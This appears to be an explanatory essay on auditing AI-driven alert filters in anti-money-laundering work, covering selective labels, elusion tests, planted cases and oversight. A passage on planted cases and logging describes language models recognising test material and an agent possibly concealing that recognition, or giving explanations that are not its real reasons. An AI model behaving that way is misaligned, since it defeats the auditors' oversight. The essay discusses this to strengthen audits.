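The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as one of its examples. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. The judge may also notice things that aren't in the file, such as how the defendant behaves in court. Released and jailed defendants may therefore differ even when their files look the same, and a correction based on the files alone would miss this difference.

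Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this with a method they call contraction, which uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 fail to return. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 70 fail to return. The researchers have an algorithm pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. If only 50 of the remaining 800 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison uses only defendants who were released, so nobody has to guess what the jailed defendants would have done. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also uses differences between judges to compare strict and lenient detention.

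In a bank, the filter that escalates more corresponds to the lenient judge, because more of its cases get a verdict. Suppose the bank randomly assigns another 10,000 cases to a second filter, which escalates 2,000, and 150 of those deserve it. The first batch should contain about as many deserving cases as the second, so the first filter must have missed roughly 50 or more. That rules out the second world, where it missed only 10. If only 105 of the second filter's escalations deserve it, the bank learns much less, because the remaining misses may be among cases that both filters would close.

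Random assignment also shows how much better one filter is than the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) uses it to compare people who get an AI's advice with people who don't. This gives the difference in their errors, even though nobody knows how many errors either group made. Likewise, the filter that found 150 cases missed about 50 fewer than the other, whatever the total. Catching those 50 is worth $100,000, and the filter's 1,000 extra reviews cost $50,000.

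When an agent has been tested only on old records, some of its decisions can't be checked, because the records show only what happened after the decisions people made. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this problem at a company that made small loans. The company could check whether a borrower repaid a loan that an officer granted and the AI would have refused, but it had no repayment record for loans that the officer refused and the AI would have granted.

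Suppose a new agent, tested on the old filter's record, also picks 1,000 cases. The old filter escalated 800 of them, including 85 of the 100 deserving cases it found. The other 200 have no verdict, so the new agent's total could be anywhere from 85 to 285. A vendor that counts those 200 as innocent will conclude that the new agent is worse than the old filter, even if all 200 were launderers.

Comparing lenient and strict reviewers fails in several situations:

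- If senior analysts get the hardest alerts, their results differ because the alerts differ.
- Investigators must judge a case the same way whichever filter escalated it. The radiologists who changed their standards when cancer became common show that this can't be taken for granted.
- The comparison reveals nothing about a type of case that everyone closes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes. In a bank, that could turn a blind spot shared by all the analysts into a label of "innocent".
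- Some reviewers have to be more lenient than others. Twenty analysts will differ, but twenty copies of one agent with the same instructions have much the same threshold. A bank that replaces its first-level analysts with one agent therefore loses this way of detecting misses, unless it deliberately runs different versions side by side.

### Three rounds of retraining

Many organisations use reviewers' verdicts to train or adjust the next version of the filter, as the bank in Hong Kong did with its account-opening engine. The current filter's decisions then determine what that version can learn.

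Suppose the filter in the first world receives 2,000 alerts about trade payments in each round, and 100 of them (5 percent, twice the break-even rate) deserve attention. In the first round, the filter escalates 400 of these alerts. Reviewers find 20 real cases among them, so the filter has missed the other 80. In every round, the filter also escalates 600 alerts of other types, which include 80 real cases, and misses another 20.

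The bank trains the next filter on everything in its files and records each closed alert as innocent. The files contain 20 real cases among 2,000 trade alerts. That rate of 1 percent is below the 2.5 percent cutoff, so the new filter closes all trade alerts. By the third round, launderers have noticed, and 150 of the trade alerts deserve attention.

| Round | Escalated | Precision | Misses | Recall | Rate for trade alerts in the files |
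|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 600 | 13% | 120 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 600 | 13% | 170 | 32% | 0.3% |

The more launderers use trade payments, the safer trade payments look in the files, because every round adds another 2,000 alerts marked innocent.

In this example, the bank could have avoided the mistake by training only on alerts with a verdict, since 20 real cases in 400 reviews is the correct 5 percent. But that method can also fail. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a lender with two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The lender's model has a single setting that raises one group's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. At first, the lender lends only to the first group. All of them repay, so retraining raises their score to its maximum, which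 pushes the second group's score to its minimum. The model then rates the second group as very risky, though its data contains no defaults. A model with a separate setting for each group wouldn't make this mistake, but it would still learn nothing about the second group.

Checking a few closed cases doesn't help if the bank simply counts the errors reviewers find. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a screening filter that flagged too many cases after a rule change. A search program (not a language model) proposed adjustments, and reviewers checked every flagged case but only 5 percent of the cleared ones. When the system accepted any adjustment that reduced the errors reviewers found, it accepted 309 that made the filter worse. In 49 of 90 runs, the final filter missed more than 10 percent of the cases it should have flagged.

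For example, if an adjustment to the filter removes 50 false positives but adds 100 misses, it produces 50 more errors overall. Reviewers would see all 50 improvements, but if they check only 5 percent of the cases the filter holds back, they would find only about five of the new misses. To estimate the total number of misses, the bank would have to count each one found in the check as 20.

Akhtyamov also tried a stricter test that compared each adjustment with the right answers for past cases. The system then accepted 144 adjustments, none of which increased errors on a separate set of past cases. This test was possible because the simulation used a fixed rule about company ownership and types of name match to define the right answers, but banks have no such rule for money laundering.

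An agent can inherit an earlier filter's blind spots without retraining. In the test on synthetic bank alerts, the best language-model system looked up similar past alerts before it made a recommendation. If an earlier filter closed those alerts without human review, the agent is basing its recommendation on that filter's unchecked guesses.

The loop depends on the filter controlling which outcomes enter the training data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) notes that the loop does not occur if cases enter the data whatever the decision was. Police inquiries and tips from branch staff are useful partly because they can concern customers whose alerts the filter closed.

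### SARs as labels

We have so far assumed that the verdicts on escalated cases are correct. In practice, banks often train their models on whether an alert led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), which records only the bank's decision to report someone. If analysts file SARs defensively, the model learns to recognise the cases that make analysts nervous.

In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) trained models on data from Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. The laundering cases were 148 claims that the insurer had refused and reported. Fremtind settles 99.9 percent of claims without investigating them and treats these as legitimate. If investigators reviewed the top 2 to 6 percent of claims in the best model's ranking, they would see about 65 percent of the reported cases.

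This recall figure covers only the cases the insurer had already caught. If Fremtind had paid another 148 launderers without noticing, and the model had ranked none of them highly, the model's true recall would be about 32 percent. If the model had ranked some of them highly, the test would have counted them as false alarms.

The labels also depend on how the insurer investigates. It looks into laundering only when it is already investigating a claim for fraud, so a launderer whose claim raises no suspicion of fraud can't get the label. The evidence behind the labels also varies in strength. In one case, a car's electronic systems identified it as a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, a customer's income seemed too low for the goods in the claim, and the investigator saw no need to ask for bank statements. The model learns from both as equally certain examples of laundering.

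Goldar and colleagues found no money laundering prosecutions in public court records for any of the reported cases, so no court confirmed any of the labels. The customers may still have been guilty, since prosecutors may have lacked the time or evidence to bring charges.

Banks can't easily find better labels. They generally receive little feedback on the reports they file, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022). *AMLgentex* (2025) says that even when a case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely learns of it promptly, if at all. By the time it does, the launderers may well have changed their methods.

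### Fewer escalations and higher precision

A manager comparing the first and third rounds of the retraining example would see 40 percent fewer escalations and a rise in precision from 10 to 13 percent. Misses rose from 100 to 170, but they don't appear in any report. The number of real cases found fell from 100 to 80, which should worry the manager, though it could also mean there was less laundering.

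Even a steady number of cases that reviewers agree deserved escalation doesn't prove that the filter is working. For example, a new agent might escalate 500 of 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, and reviewers might again find 100 that deserved it.

| | Old filter | New agent, same amount of crime | New agent, more crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Deserving cases found | 100 | 100 | 100 |
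| Precision | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Misses | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Recall | 50% | 50% | 33% |

In the middle column, the agent has saved 500 reviews without missing any more cases. In the last column, launderers have found a gap, and the bank misses twice as many cases as before. The manager sees the same improvement either way. If the bank randomly split one month's cases between the two filters, it could at least tell whether the agent finds less laundering than the old filter, because both would get about the same amount of crime.

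## How can an escalation policy be audited?

To estimate how many cases a filter wrongly closed, somebody has to review closed cases or test the filter on cases whose correct outcome is already known. Each of the several methods for doing this misses something that another detects, so an organisation that relies on a filter will usually need more than one.

### Random review of closed cases

The simplest method is to draw closed cases at random and have investigators review them as if the filter had escalated them. Suppose a filter closes 100,000 cases in a month, and investigators review 300 of them and find no misses. If 1 percent of all closed cases were misses, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The bank can therefore be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 percent of the closed cases, or 1,000, were misses.

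*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this calculation to surgeons, who may believe an operation is safe because they have never seen a certain complication. If n cases contain no events, the upper limit for the rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, the bank needs about 3,000 reviews without a miss, which cost $150,000 at $50 each.

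The 3 comes from the 95 percent confidence level. For other levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact upper limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. After 300 clean reviews, a bank that wants 99 percent confidence has to allow for about 1,500 misses instead of 1,000.

If the investigators find misses, the bank estimates the total from the miss rate. With three misses in 3,000 reviews, it would estimate about 100 among 100,000 closed cases, but the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 290.

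The size of the sample matters far more than the size of the queue, so a small bank needs almost as many reviews as a large one, though it can spread them over time. If it reviews 100 closed cases a month for a year and finds no misses, it can put the miss rate below 0.25 percent. This works only if the filter stays the same all year. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a track record collected under one model version or prompt describes that configuration. If the vendor swaps the model halfway through the year, half of the reviews describe a filter the bank no longer uses.

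A bank doesn't always need to rule out very low miss rates. In the running example, reviewing a group of cases is worth the cost once 2.5 percent of them deserve it, and 120 reviews with no misses are enough to rule out a rate that high. Deciding whether to keep closing a type of case therefore takes far fewer reviews than estimating how many misses there are.

### Elusion tests

Lawyers call this kind of sample an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that answer the other side's requests, known as responsive documents, and companies use software to discard most of their files unread. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, a trade association for people who do this work, describes the test for technology-assisted review (TAR). Reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents, and the elusion rate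 is the share that are responsive.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points. That margin is meant for rates near 50 percent, so a sample this size can still leave a wide range for the number of rare misses. If a bank finds 12 misses in 2,399 closed cases, the estimated miss rate is 0.5 percent, with a range of about 0.26 to 0.87 percent, so 100,000 closed cases could contain from about 260 to 870 misses.

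A low elusion rate also doesn't guarantee high recall, though people tend to read it that way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them responsive. The software selects 8,500, and lawyers sample 1,500 of the rest and find 10 responsive ones. That elusion rate of 0.67 percent implies about 3,300 missed documents and a recall of 67 percent, with a range of 41 to 83 percent. The range should be wider, because the total of 10,000 also came from a sample but is treated as exact. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

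They also point out that estimating recall to within 5 points requires a sample with 385 responsive documents, not 385 documents in total, as is commonly believed. If 2 percent of a bank's alerts deserve attention, the bank would have to review about 19,000 alerts to find that many, at a cost of more than $960,000. Most banks will have to accept a rough estimate of recall.

An elusion test also does not measure the mistakes people make when they review the documents the software has selected. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, show how losses multiply across stages. If keyword searches keep 70 percent of the responsive documents, the software finds 80 percent of those and reviewers recognise 75 percent of the ones they receive, overall recall is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 percent. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends sampling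 the documents that people have already read as well as the discarded ones. A bank has the same three stages in its monitoring software, its agent and its investigators.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered an audit of this type in a price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Each company that used software to exclude documents had to sample 500 documents it had marked responsive, 500 that its reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded unread. It then used each sample to estimate the number of responsive documents in the whole group, and calculated recall from the three totals. Grossman signed the order as the court's special master, so her article and the order are not independent support for the method. A later order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Peanut Farmers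 Antitrust Litigation* (2020), asked for a recall estimate accurate to within 3 percentage points, but capped the sample of rejected documents at 2,500 in case that accuracy was impossible to reach.

Under both orders, a recall of 70 to 80 percent is consistent with a good review, but the content of the missed documents also matters. A bank should likewise examine what it missed, because missing one laundering network matters more than missing ten small doubtful deposits.

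### Sampling some cases more heavily

Auditors who sample closed cases at random spend most of their time on obviously innocent ones. Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups and takes a larger share from the groups where misses are more likely. To correct for the uneven sampling, the bank weights each miss by the inverse of its case's chance of selection, so a miss in a group sampled at 1 in 90 counts as 90 misses.

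Suppose investigators review 2,000 of 100,000 closed cases, half of them from the 10,000 closest to the threshold.

| Closed cases | Number | Reviewed | Misses found | Each stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| All others | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 32 | | 480 |

Without the weights, 32 misses in 2,000 reviews would suggest 1,600 misses instead of 480.

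Stratifying improves precision only slightly here, because most of the uncertainty comes from the two misses in the large group. The standard error of the total is about 140, compared with 155 for a simple random sample of the same size. The larger benefit is that the investigators find 32 missed cases instead of about 10, which gives them more examples to learn from when they adjust the filter.

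The weights work only if every closed case has some chance of selection and the bank knows what that chance was. If the auditors never sample alerts below $1,000 because they seem harmless, no weight can correct for the missing alerts. Stratifying by the filter's score also doesn't help with a kind of laundering that the filter scores as low-risk. Jarmak advises sampling strata where the monitor is expected to fail. For a bank, these might be new products, recently changed rules and customers whose records are in a language the agent handles badly.

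### Planted cases

Airports use fake threats to test the screeners who filter bags. With threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether they answered correctly. The airport records each screener's hit rate, the share of fake threats they detected. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low has to retrain and pass a test before resuming work.

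Auditors don't have to judge whether a planted case deserved escalation. Planted cases also let them measure recall directly, but only for the kinds of case that somebody thought to plant. If a bank plants 100 laundering cases and the agent escalates 88, its recall on similar cases is probably between 80 and 94 percent. The bank would have to review thousands of real closed cases to estimate recall as precisely.

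The value of the result depends on how realistic the fakes are. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a study in which 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 X-ray images with fake threats projected onto them. The screeners' hit rate at work was 88 percent. But after a correction for the extra missed images deliberately included in the sample, 34 percent of the images either contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8 percent for threats projected onto bags and 65 percent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray.

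A screener who learns to spot unconvincing fake images gets a good hit rate without getting better at finding weapons. The researchers had trained the raters to look for flaws, so screeners at work may notice fewer flaws than the raters did. When the raters gave an overall impression, they said only 14 percent of the images looked artificial.

Language models may be good at noticing such clues. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. The study compared closed models from three companies, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

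The researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores don't show that an agent would wonder about this unprompted or act differently if it did. Most of the test material was also easy to recognise as a benchmark. A single fake alert in a bank's ordinary queue should be harder to detect, because the instructions, tools and other alerts are all real.

But fake alerts can also contain clues that they are fake. Li and colleagues found that models' ratings depended partly on which model had written the real-use records. If a bank has one language model invent all its fake customers, their files may share a recognizable style. An agent may also look up a business customer in a company register and find no record of it. It is safer to start from confirmed past cases, change the names, dates and amounts, and make the agent's tools return matching records.

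The bank can test whether planted alerts look real by giving a separate copy of the model a mixture of planted and real alerts and having it identify the planted ones. If the copy does much better than chance, the bank should make the planted alerts more realistic before it trusts the recall figure. Staff also have to remove planted cases before anyone files a suspicious activity report on a fictional customer, and keep them out of the next filter's training data.

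### A second filter

A bank can also run a second filter over the same cases and compare what the two find. Suppose the first filter finds 60 deserving cases, the second finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second filter has found half of the first one's cases. If it finds half of all deserving cases, there must be 100 in total. In general,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each filter found and m is the overlap. Together the filters found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 cases, so about 20 escaped both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

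This takes little human time because people only have to review the cases that at least one filter escalates. But the formula assumes that the cases the first filter misses are no harder for the second to find than the cases the first filter catches. If there were another 100 cases of a type that neither filter recognises, the counts would still be 60, 50 and 30 and the estimate would still be 100, but 120 cases would have got past both filters instead of 20.

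In Sharma's fraud experiment, the classifier and the agent were both wrong in 15 of the 60 cases. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened in about six. The high overlap isn't surprising, because all the cases were doubtful. Sharma also tried sending cases to a person when the agent contradicted a confident classifier. This rule escalated two cases, both of which the agent had got wrong, but it missed the agent's other 19 errors.

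Two prompts for the same language model are likely to share many blind spots. A fixed rule, a statistical model of payment networks and a language model from another company should share fewer, particularly if they use different records. Filters can also be too different. If one specialises in cash and the other in wire transfers, only 5 cases might appear in both the first filter's 60 and the second's 50, and the formula would give an absurd total of 600.

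With three or more filters, statisticians can use Chao's estimator to estimate how many cases every filter missed, based on how many cases were found by exactly one filter and how many by exactly two. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applied it to legal document review to estimate how many relevant documents reviewers had not yet found. In simulations, a cautious version that used the 95 percent interval instead of the best estimate reached about the same recall as earlier methods with less work. The estimator allows for some cases being harder to find than others, but it can't count cases that no filter could find.

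### Replaying old cases after a change

Whenever the bank changes the model, prompt or threshold, it can test the new version on past alerts before using it. Suppose the old and new versions agree on 9,700 of 10,000 alerts. The new version closes 120 alerts that the old one escalated, and the files show that 6 of these were rightly escalated. It also escalates 180 that the old one closed. Those have no verdict because of the selective labels problem, so investigators review them for $9,000 and find 15 that should have been escalated. Overall, the new version catches nine more of the alerts that should be escalated.

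This comparison doesn't show how many cases both versions missed. Some of the 300 disagreements may also be due to chance, because verdicts can vary from run to run, as those of Claude Code's checker did. The bank should run the old version twice to measure this variation.

A change of threshold is the easiest policy change to replay. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a method for agents that finish their work before anyone decides whether to escalate it. Because the decision comes last, it can't affect the work, so auditors can compare many thresholds on the same saved runs. The paper warns that reviewers' success rates may not carry over, because a more selective policy may send them harder cases.

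A new prompt or model is harder to test on old alerts, because it may change what the agent looks up. The old file contains only the records that the old version requested. If the bank lets the new version search today, the new version may find a newspaper report of the customer's arrest that was published after the alert. The bank needs a copy of the records as they were at the time of the alert, and even then a recent model's training data may include the arrest.

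*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) studies situations that a new agent will often meet but that are rare or missing in the old agent's records. If they are rare, reweighting the old records works, though the estimate becomes less reliable as the weights grow. If the old agent never met them, more of its records won't help. The paper's method runs a limited number of tests on these situations and combines the results with the old records. It gave better estimates than the records alone in two simulated environments and with real driving data from the self-driving car company Waymo. The equivalent for a bank is to spend most of the review budget on alerts that the new version treats differently from the old one, as in the example above.

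### Working back from known crimes

Some launderers are discovered later through an arrest, a police inquiry or a tip from another customer. Staff can then check what the filter did with the alerts on those customers. Suppose the police identify 40 launderers among a bank's customers. Ten never triggered an alert, which is a failure of the monitoring software. The filter escalated alerts on 18 of the other 30 and closed all the alerts on 12, so it appears to have missed 40 percent of the launderers whose alerts it received.

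If the police found ten of those 18 customers because the bank had reported them, the filter must have escalated those ten customers' alerts. Excluding them, the filter missed 12 of 20, or 60 percent. The bank should count only people the police found without its reports. Even that group represents only the kinds of crime that police are good at finding.

This evidence also arrives late, sometimes years after the bank has replaced the filter, but it remains the best check on blind spots that the filter, the auditors and the people who write planted cases share. The bank should attach each late discovery to the original decision, as Jarmak recommends, because otherwise the old decision still counts as a success.

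### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor's verdict is also an opinion, and another expert might disagree with it. According to Grossman and Cormack, if one expert reads an entire collection of documents and a second expert's judgement counts as the truth, the first typically gets a recall and precision of about 65 percent. A majority vote of three experts gets about 75 percent. Deciding whether activity looks like money laundering is at least as subjective as deciding whether a document is relevant.

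When misses are rare, even a careful auditor can badly overestimate their number. Suppose 100,000 closed cases include 200 misses, and a sample of 3,000 includes 6 of them. The auditor recognises 5 of the 6 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 2,994 cases, which is 30. The auditor therefore reports 35 misses in the sample and estimates about 1,170 among all the closed cases, instead of 200.

A second auditor can remove most of these errors by reviewing the 35 flagged cases for $1,750. The second auditor should get some unflagged cases in the same batch, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they will expect every case to be suspicious, and nobody will have a chance to catch the miss that the first auditor overlooked. A third person can settle disagreements.

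Auditors also shouldn't know what the filter decided. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who do know to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the answer from people's body language. The Illinois court required companies to mix the three samples together and give them to an expert without showing which sample each document came from. At a bank, mixing in escalated cases also lets auditors see real laundering often enough to stay alert for it.

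Blind review doesn't help if the judgements used to audit the filter also shaped it. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, warn that lawyers often use one set of review decisions to train a system, to decide when to stop the review and to measure the system's recall. A filter trained to imitate one investigator will look good when that investigator audits it.

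Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass in which auditors see the original decision and may change their minds, with a log of every change. This lets auditors correct real oversights, but it also lets them defer to the filter. Publishing the estimate from both before and after the second pass is safest.

### What the bank has to log

Most of these methods are impossible if the bank kept only the words "closed, no suspicion". For each case, it needs a record of

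- the customer data, transactions and search results as the filter saw them, including searches that failed
- the versions of the model, prompt, policy, threshold and tools
- the verdict, the score if there was one, and the time
- the chance that the case had of entering each audit sample
- each human verdict, who gave it, and whether that person had seen the agent's verdict or summary
- whether the case was planted, stored where the filter can't read it
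- anything that came out later, such as a police inquiry.

These logs contain much information about innocent customers, so the bank has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them. If it deletes them after six months, it can't replay older cases or learn much from an arrest two years later.

The log should also include the agent's explanation, but that explanation doesn't prove why the agent closed the case. An agent can write that the deposits fit a market stall's takings even if it would have closed the alert for any customer with a long history at the bank. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that internal activity distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied, and treats this as separate from what the models say about being tested. An agent could therefore recognise a planted case without mentioning it in its notes.

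An explanation is useful if it gives the auditor something to check. The auditor can look up the stall's licence and compare the stall's likely income with the deposits. The bank can test whether the stall affected the decision by removing it from a copy of the file and running the agent again. If the agent still closes the alert, the stall wasn't necessary for the decision. The bank can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's nationality, and see whether the decision changes.

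### Who chooses the sample

All the calculations above fail if somebody with an interest in the result picks the cases. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 closed cases are misses, with 2,950 among the 20,000 cases the filter was least certain about and 50 among the other 80,000. If the filter selects 300 cases from those 80,000, auditors have an 83 percent chance of finding no misses. If they do find none, the bank would announce that there are at most 1,000 misses. A random sample of 300 from all the closed cases would have contained about nine.

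A manager who has to meet a target for closed cases can get the same result less obviously. The manager might replace sampled files that have incomplete records, even though those are the cases in which the agent's searches failed, or call the first sample "unrepresentative" and draw another. The manager can also exclude whole categories before drawing the sample. A bank that doesn't like the results can stop testing, as U.S. Bank did with its below-threshold tests.

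*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff at AI companies still understand work done by AI. Auditors would have wide discretion over what to examine, but some audits should be random or stratified so that trends are meaningful. The same approach suits a bank, where auditors can follow their suspicions in part of the sample but need the random part to estimate how many cases the filter missed.

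Auditors should draw the sample after the filter has closed the cases, so that neither the agent nor its manager knows in advance which cases will be checked. If a file is missing, the auditors should report it as missing rather than draw a replacement.

It also matters who sees the results. In the chicken case, companies had to give the other side the auditor's verdict on every sampled document and copies of any missed documents that weren't legally privileged. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which LinkedIn had used a generative AI tool to decide which documents to hand over. But in June 2026, a federal judge refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency. Two days later, a court in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of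 training documents that reviewers had marked as non-responsive.

In *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter welcomed the LinkedIn ruling, arguing that AI review deserves the same treatment as older software. Treating them alike is consistent, but it leaves the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because an elusion estimate is one of the most direct ways to show that a review was deficient.

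### An audit plan for 100,000 closed cases a month

Suppose a bank's agent handles 110,000 alerts a month. It escalates 10,000 and closes 100,000. Reviewers agree that 1,400 of the escalated alerts deserved it and close the other 8,600. The auditors divide the agent's closed cases into three groups, draw random samples from all five piles, and mix the files before the blind review. These are the results after second reviews:

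| Pile | Size | Sampled | Deserving | Each stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated, reviewer agreed | 1,400 | 100 | 90 | 14 | 1,260 |
| Escalated, reviewer closed | 8,600 | 100 | 2 | 86 | 172 |
| Closed, new products | 5,000 | 300 | 12 | 16.7 | 200 |
| Closed, agent least certain | 15,000 | 300 | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| Closed, all others | 80,000 | 800 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The agent missed an estimated 600 cases out of 2,032, so its recall is about 70 percent. The reviewers then lost another 172, lowering the recall of the whole process to 62 percent. The number of cases the agent missed could be as low as about 300 or as high as 1,100, which puts its recall between roughly 55 and 80 percent.

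The bank can still decide group by group. Among alerts about new products, 4 percent of closed cases were misses, which is above the break-even rate of 2.5 percent. Escalating all 5,000 of these alerts would cost $250,000 a month and avoid $400,000 in losses. But with only 12 misses in the sample, the true rate could be as low as 2 percent. If next month's sample gives the same result, the range will narrow to about 2.6 to 5.9 percent, all above break-even, and the bank should escalate these alerts until the agent handles them better. The alerts the agent was least certain about have a miss rate of 2 percent, which is too close to break-even to decide yet. Reviewing the remaining 80,000 alerts would cost $4 million and avoid about $200,000 in losses.

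The auditors also plant 100 cases, spread across the three groups, and replay old alerts whenever the agent changes. At $50 an hour and one hour per review, the monthly costs are:

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| First review of 1,600 sampled files | $80,000 |
| Second review of 200 files | $10,000 |
| Preparing 100 planted cases (two hours each) and reviewing those the agent escalates | $15,000 |
| Reviewing 100 disagreements from replays | $5,000 |
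| Total | $110,000 |

The audit takes about 2,200 hours, or 14 full-time investigators. It costs $1.10 per closed case, and 2.2 percent of the $5 million it would cost to review everything the agent closed. In this example, the change to new-product alerts alone would bring in $150,000 a month, more than the audit costs. The largest uncertainty in the budget is how long each review takes. If auditors need four hours per sampled file to reach a reliable verdict, the total rises to about $380,000.

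After several months without a change in the agent or the results, the bank could halve the samples and pool them across months. When the vendor releases a new model, the bank should return to the full samples and start a new count.

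## Who sets the escalation policy, and who answers for it?

Even when a bank knows what its filter misses, someone needs both the power and a reason to change the filter. U.S. Bank had alarming test results for years and responded by stopping the tests. The compliance officer usually owns the escalation policy formally, but in practice the policy may depend more on whoever sets the staffing budget, writes the agent's prompt or tunes the monitoring software.

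### The right to decide and control over decisions

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A person can have formal authority without real authority when they lack information. A boss who knows little about a proposal usually does best to approve it, because an alternative picked blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then effectively makes the decision.

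Their model has a superior and a subordinate, who choose among projects that all look alike at first:

1. The superior investigates and learns what each project is worth with probability E. Raising E takes more of her time.
2. The subordinate does the same with probability e, and recommends the project he likes best.
3. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her.
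4. If she isn't, she approves his recommendation. On average it is worth αB to her, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how far the two want the same thing.

Before the cost of her own time, the superior can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose B is $100, the superior informs herself 20 percent of the time, the subordinate is informed 90 percent of the time and α is 0.7. The superior can then expect $70.40, and the subordinate has real authority over 72 percent of decisions. If α rises to 0.9, she can expect $84.80. With α still at 0.7, she would have to inform herself 59 percent of the time to expect as much. So when managers have little time to read files, it matters a great deal whether the person who tunes the filter is rewarded for what the bank wants.

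The superior in this model knows there is a decision to make. A reviewer who sees only escalated cases doesn't know there was a decision to make on the closed ones, so E is zero for those cases. Suppose an agent escalates 200 of 1,000 alerts, and reviewers check the records in half of the 200 and follow the agent's summary in the rest. The reviewers control 100 decisions and the agent controls 900, even if the bank's procedures give the reviewers authority over all 1,000.

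Aghion and Tirole predict that a subordinate gains real authority when the superior is overloaded or has to decide quickly. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they weren't involved before it was finished. A reviewer who first hears of a case after the agent has written the narrative is in much the same position.

The model also predicts when subordinates keep quiet. A subordinate gains from helping his superior become informed only if β, the share of his own benefit he can expect when she makes the choice, is greater than e, the probability that he is well informed himself. A manager who can expect 40 percent of his benefit and is 90 percent likely to be well informed does better to say nothing. That fits the behavior of U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer, who took the alert caps out of slides meant for the chief executive.

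A regulator can change this calculation by penalizing the withholding of information separately from the underlying failure. In July 2026 New York's financial regulator announced a $50 million penalty for Swedbank, a Swedish bank. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the penalty was for withholding information from the regulator and did not cover the underlying money-laundering failures.

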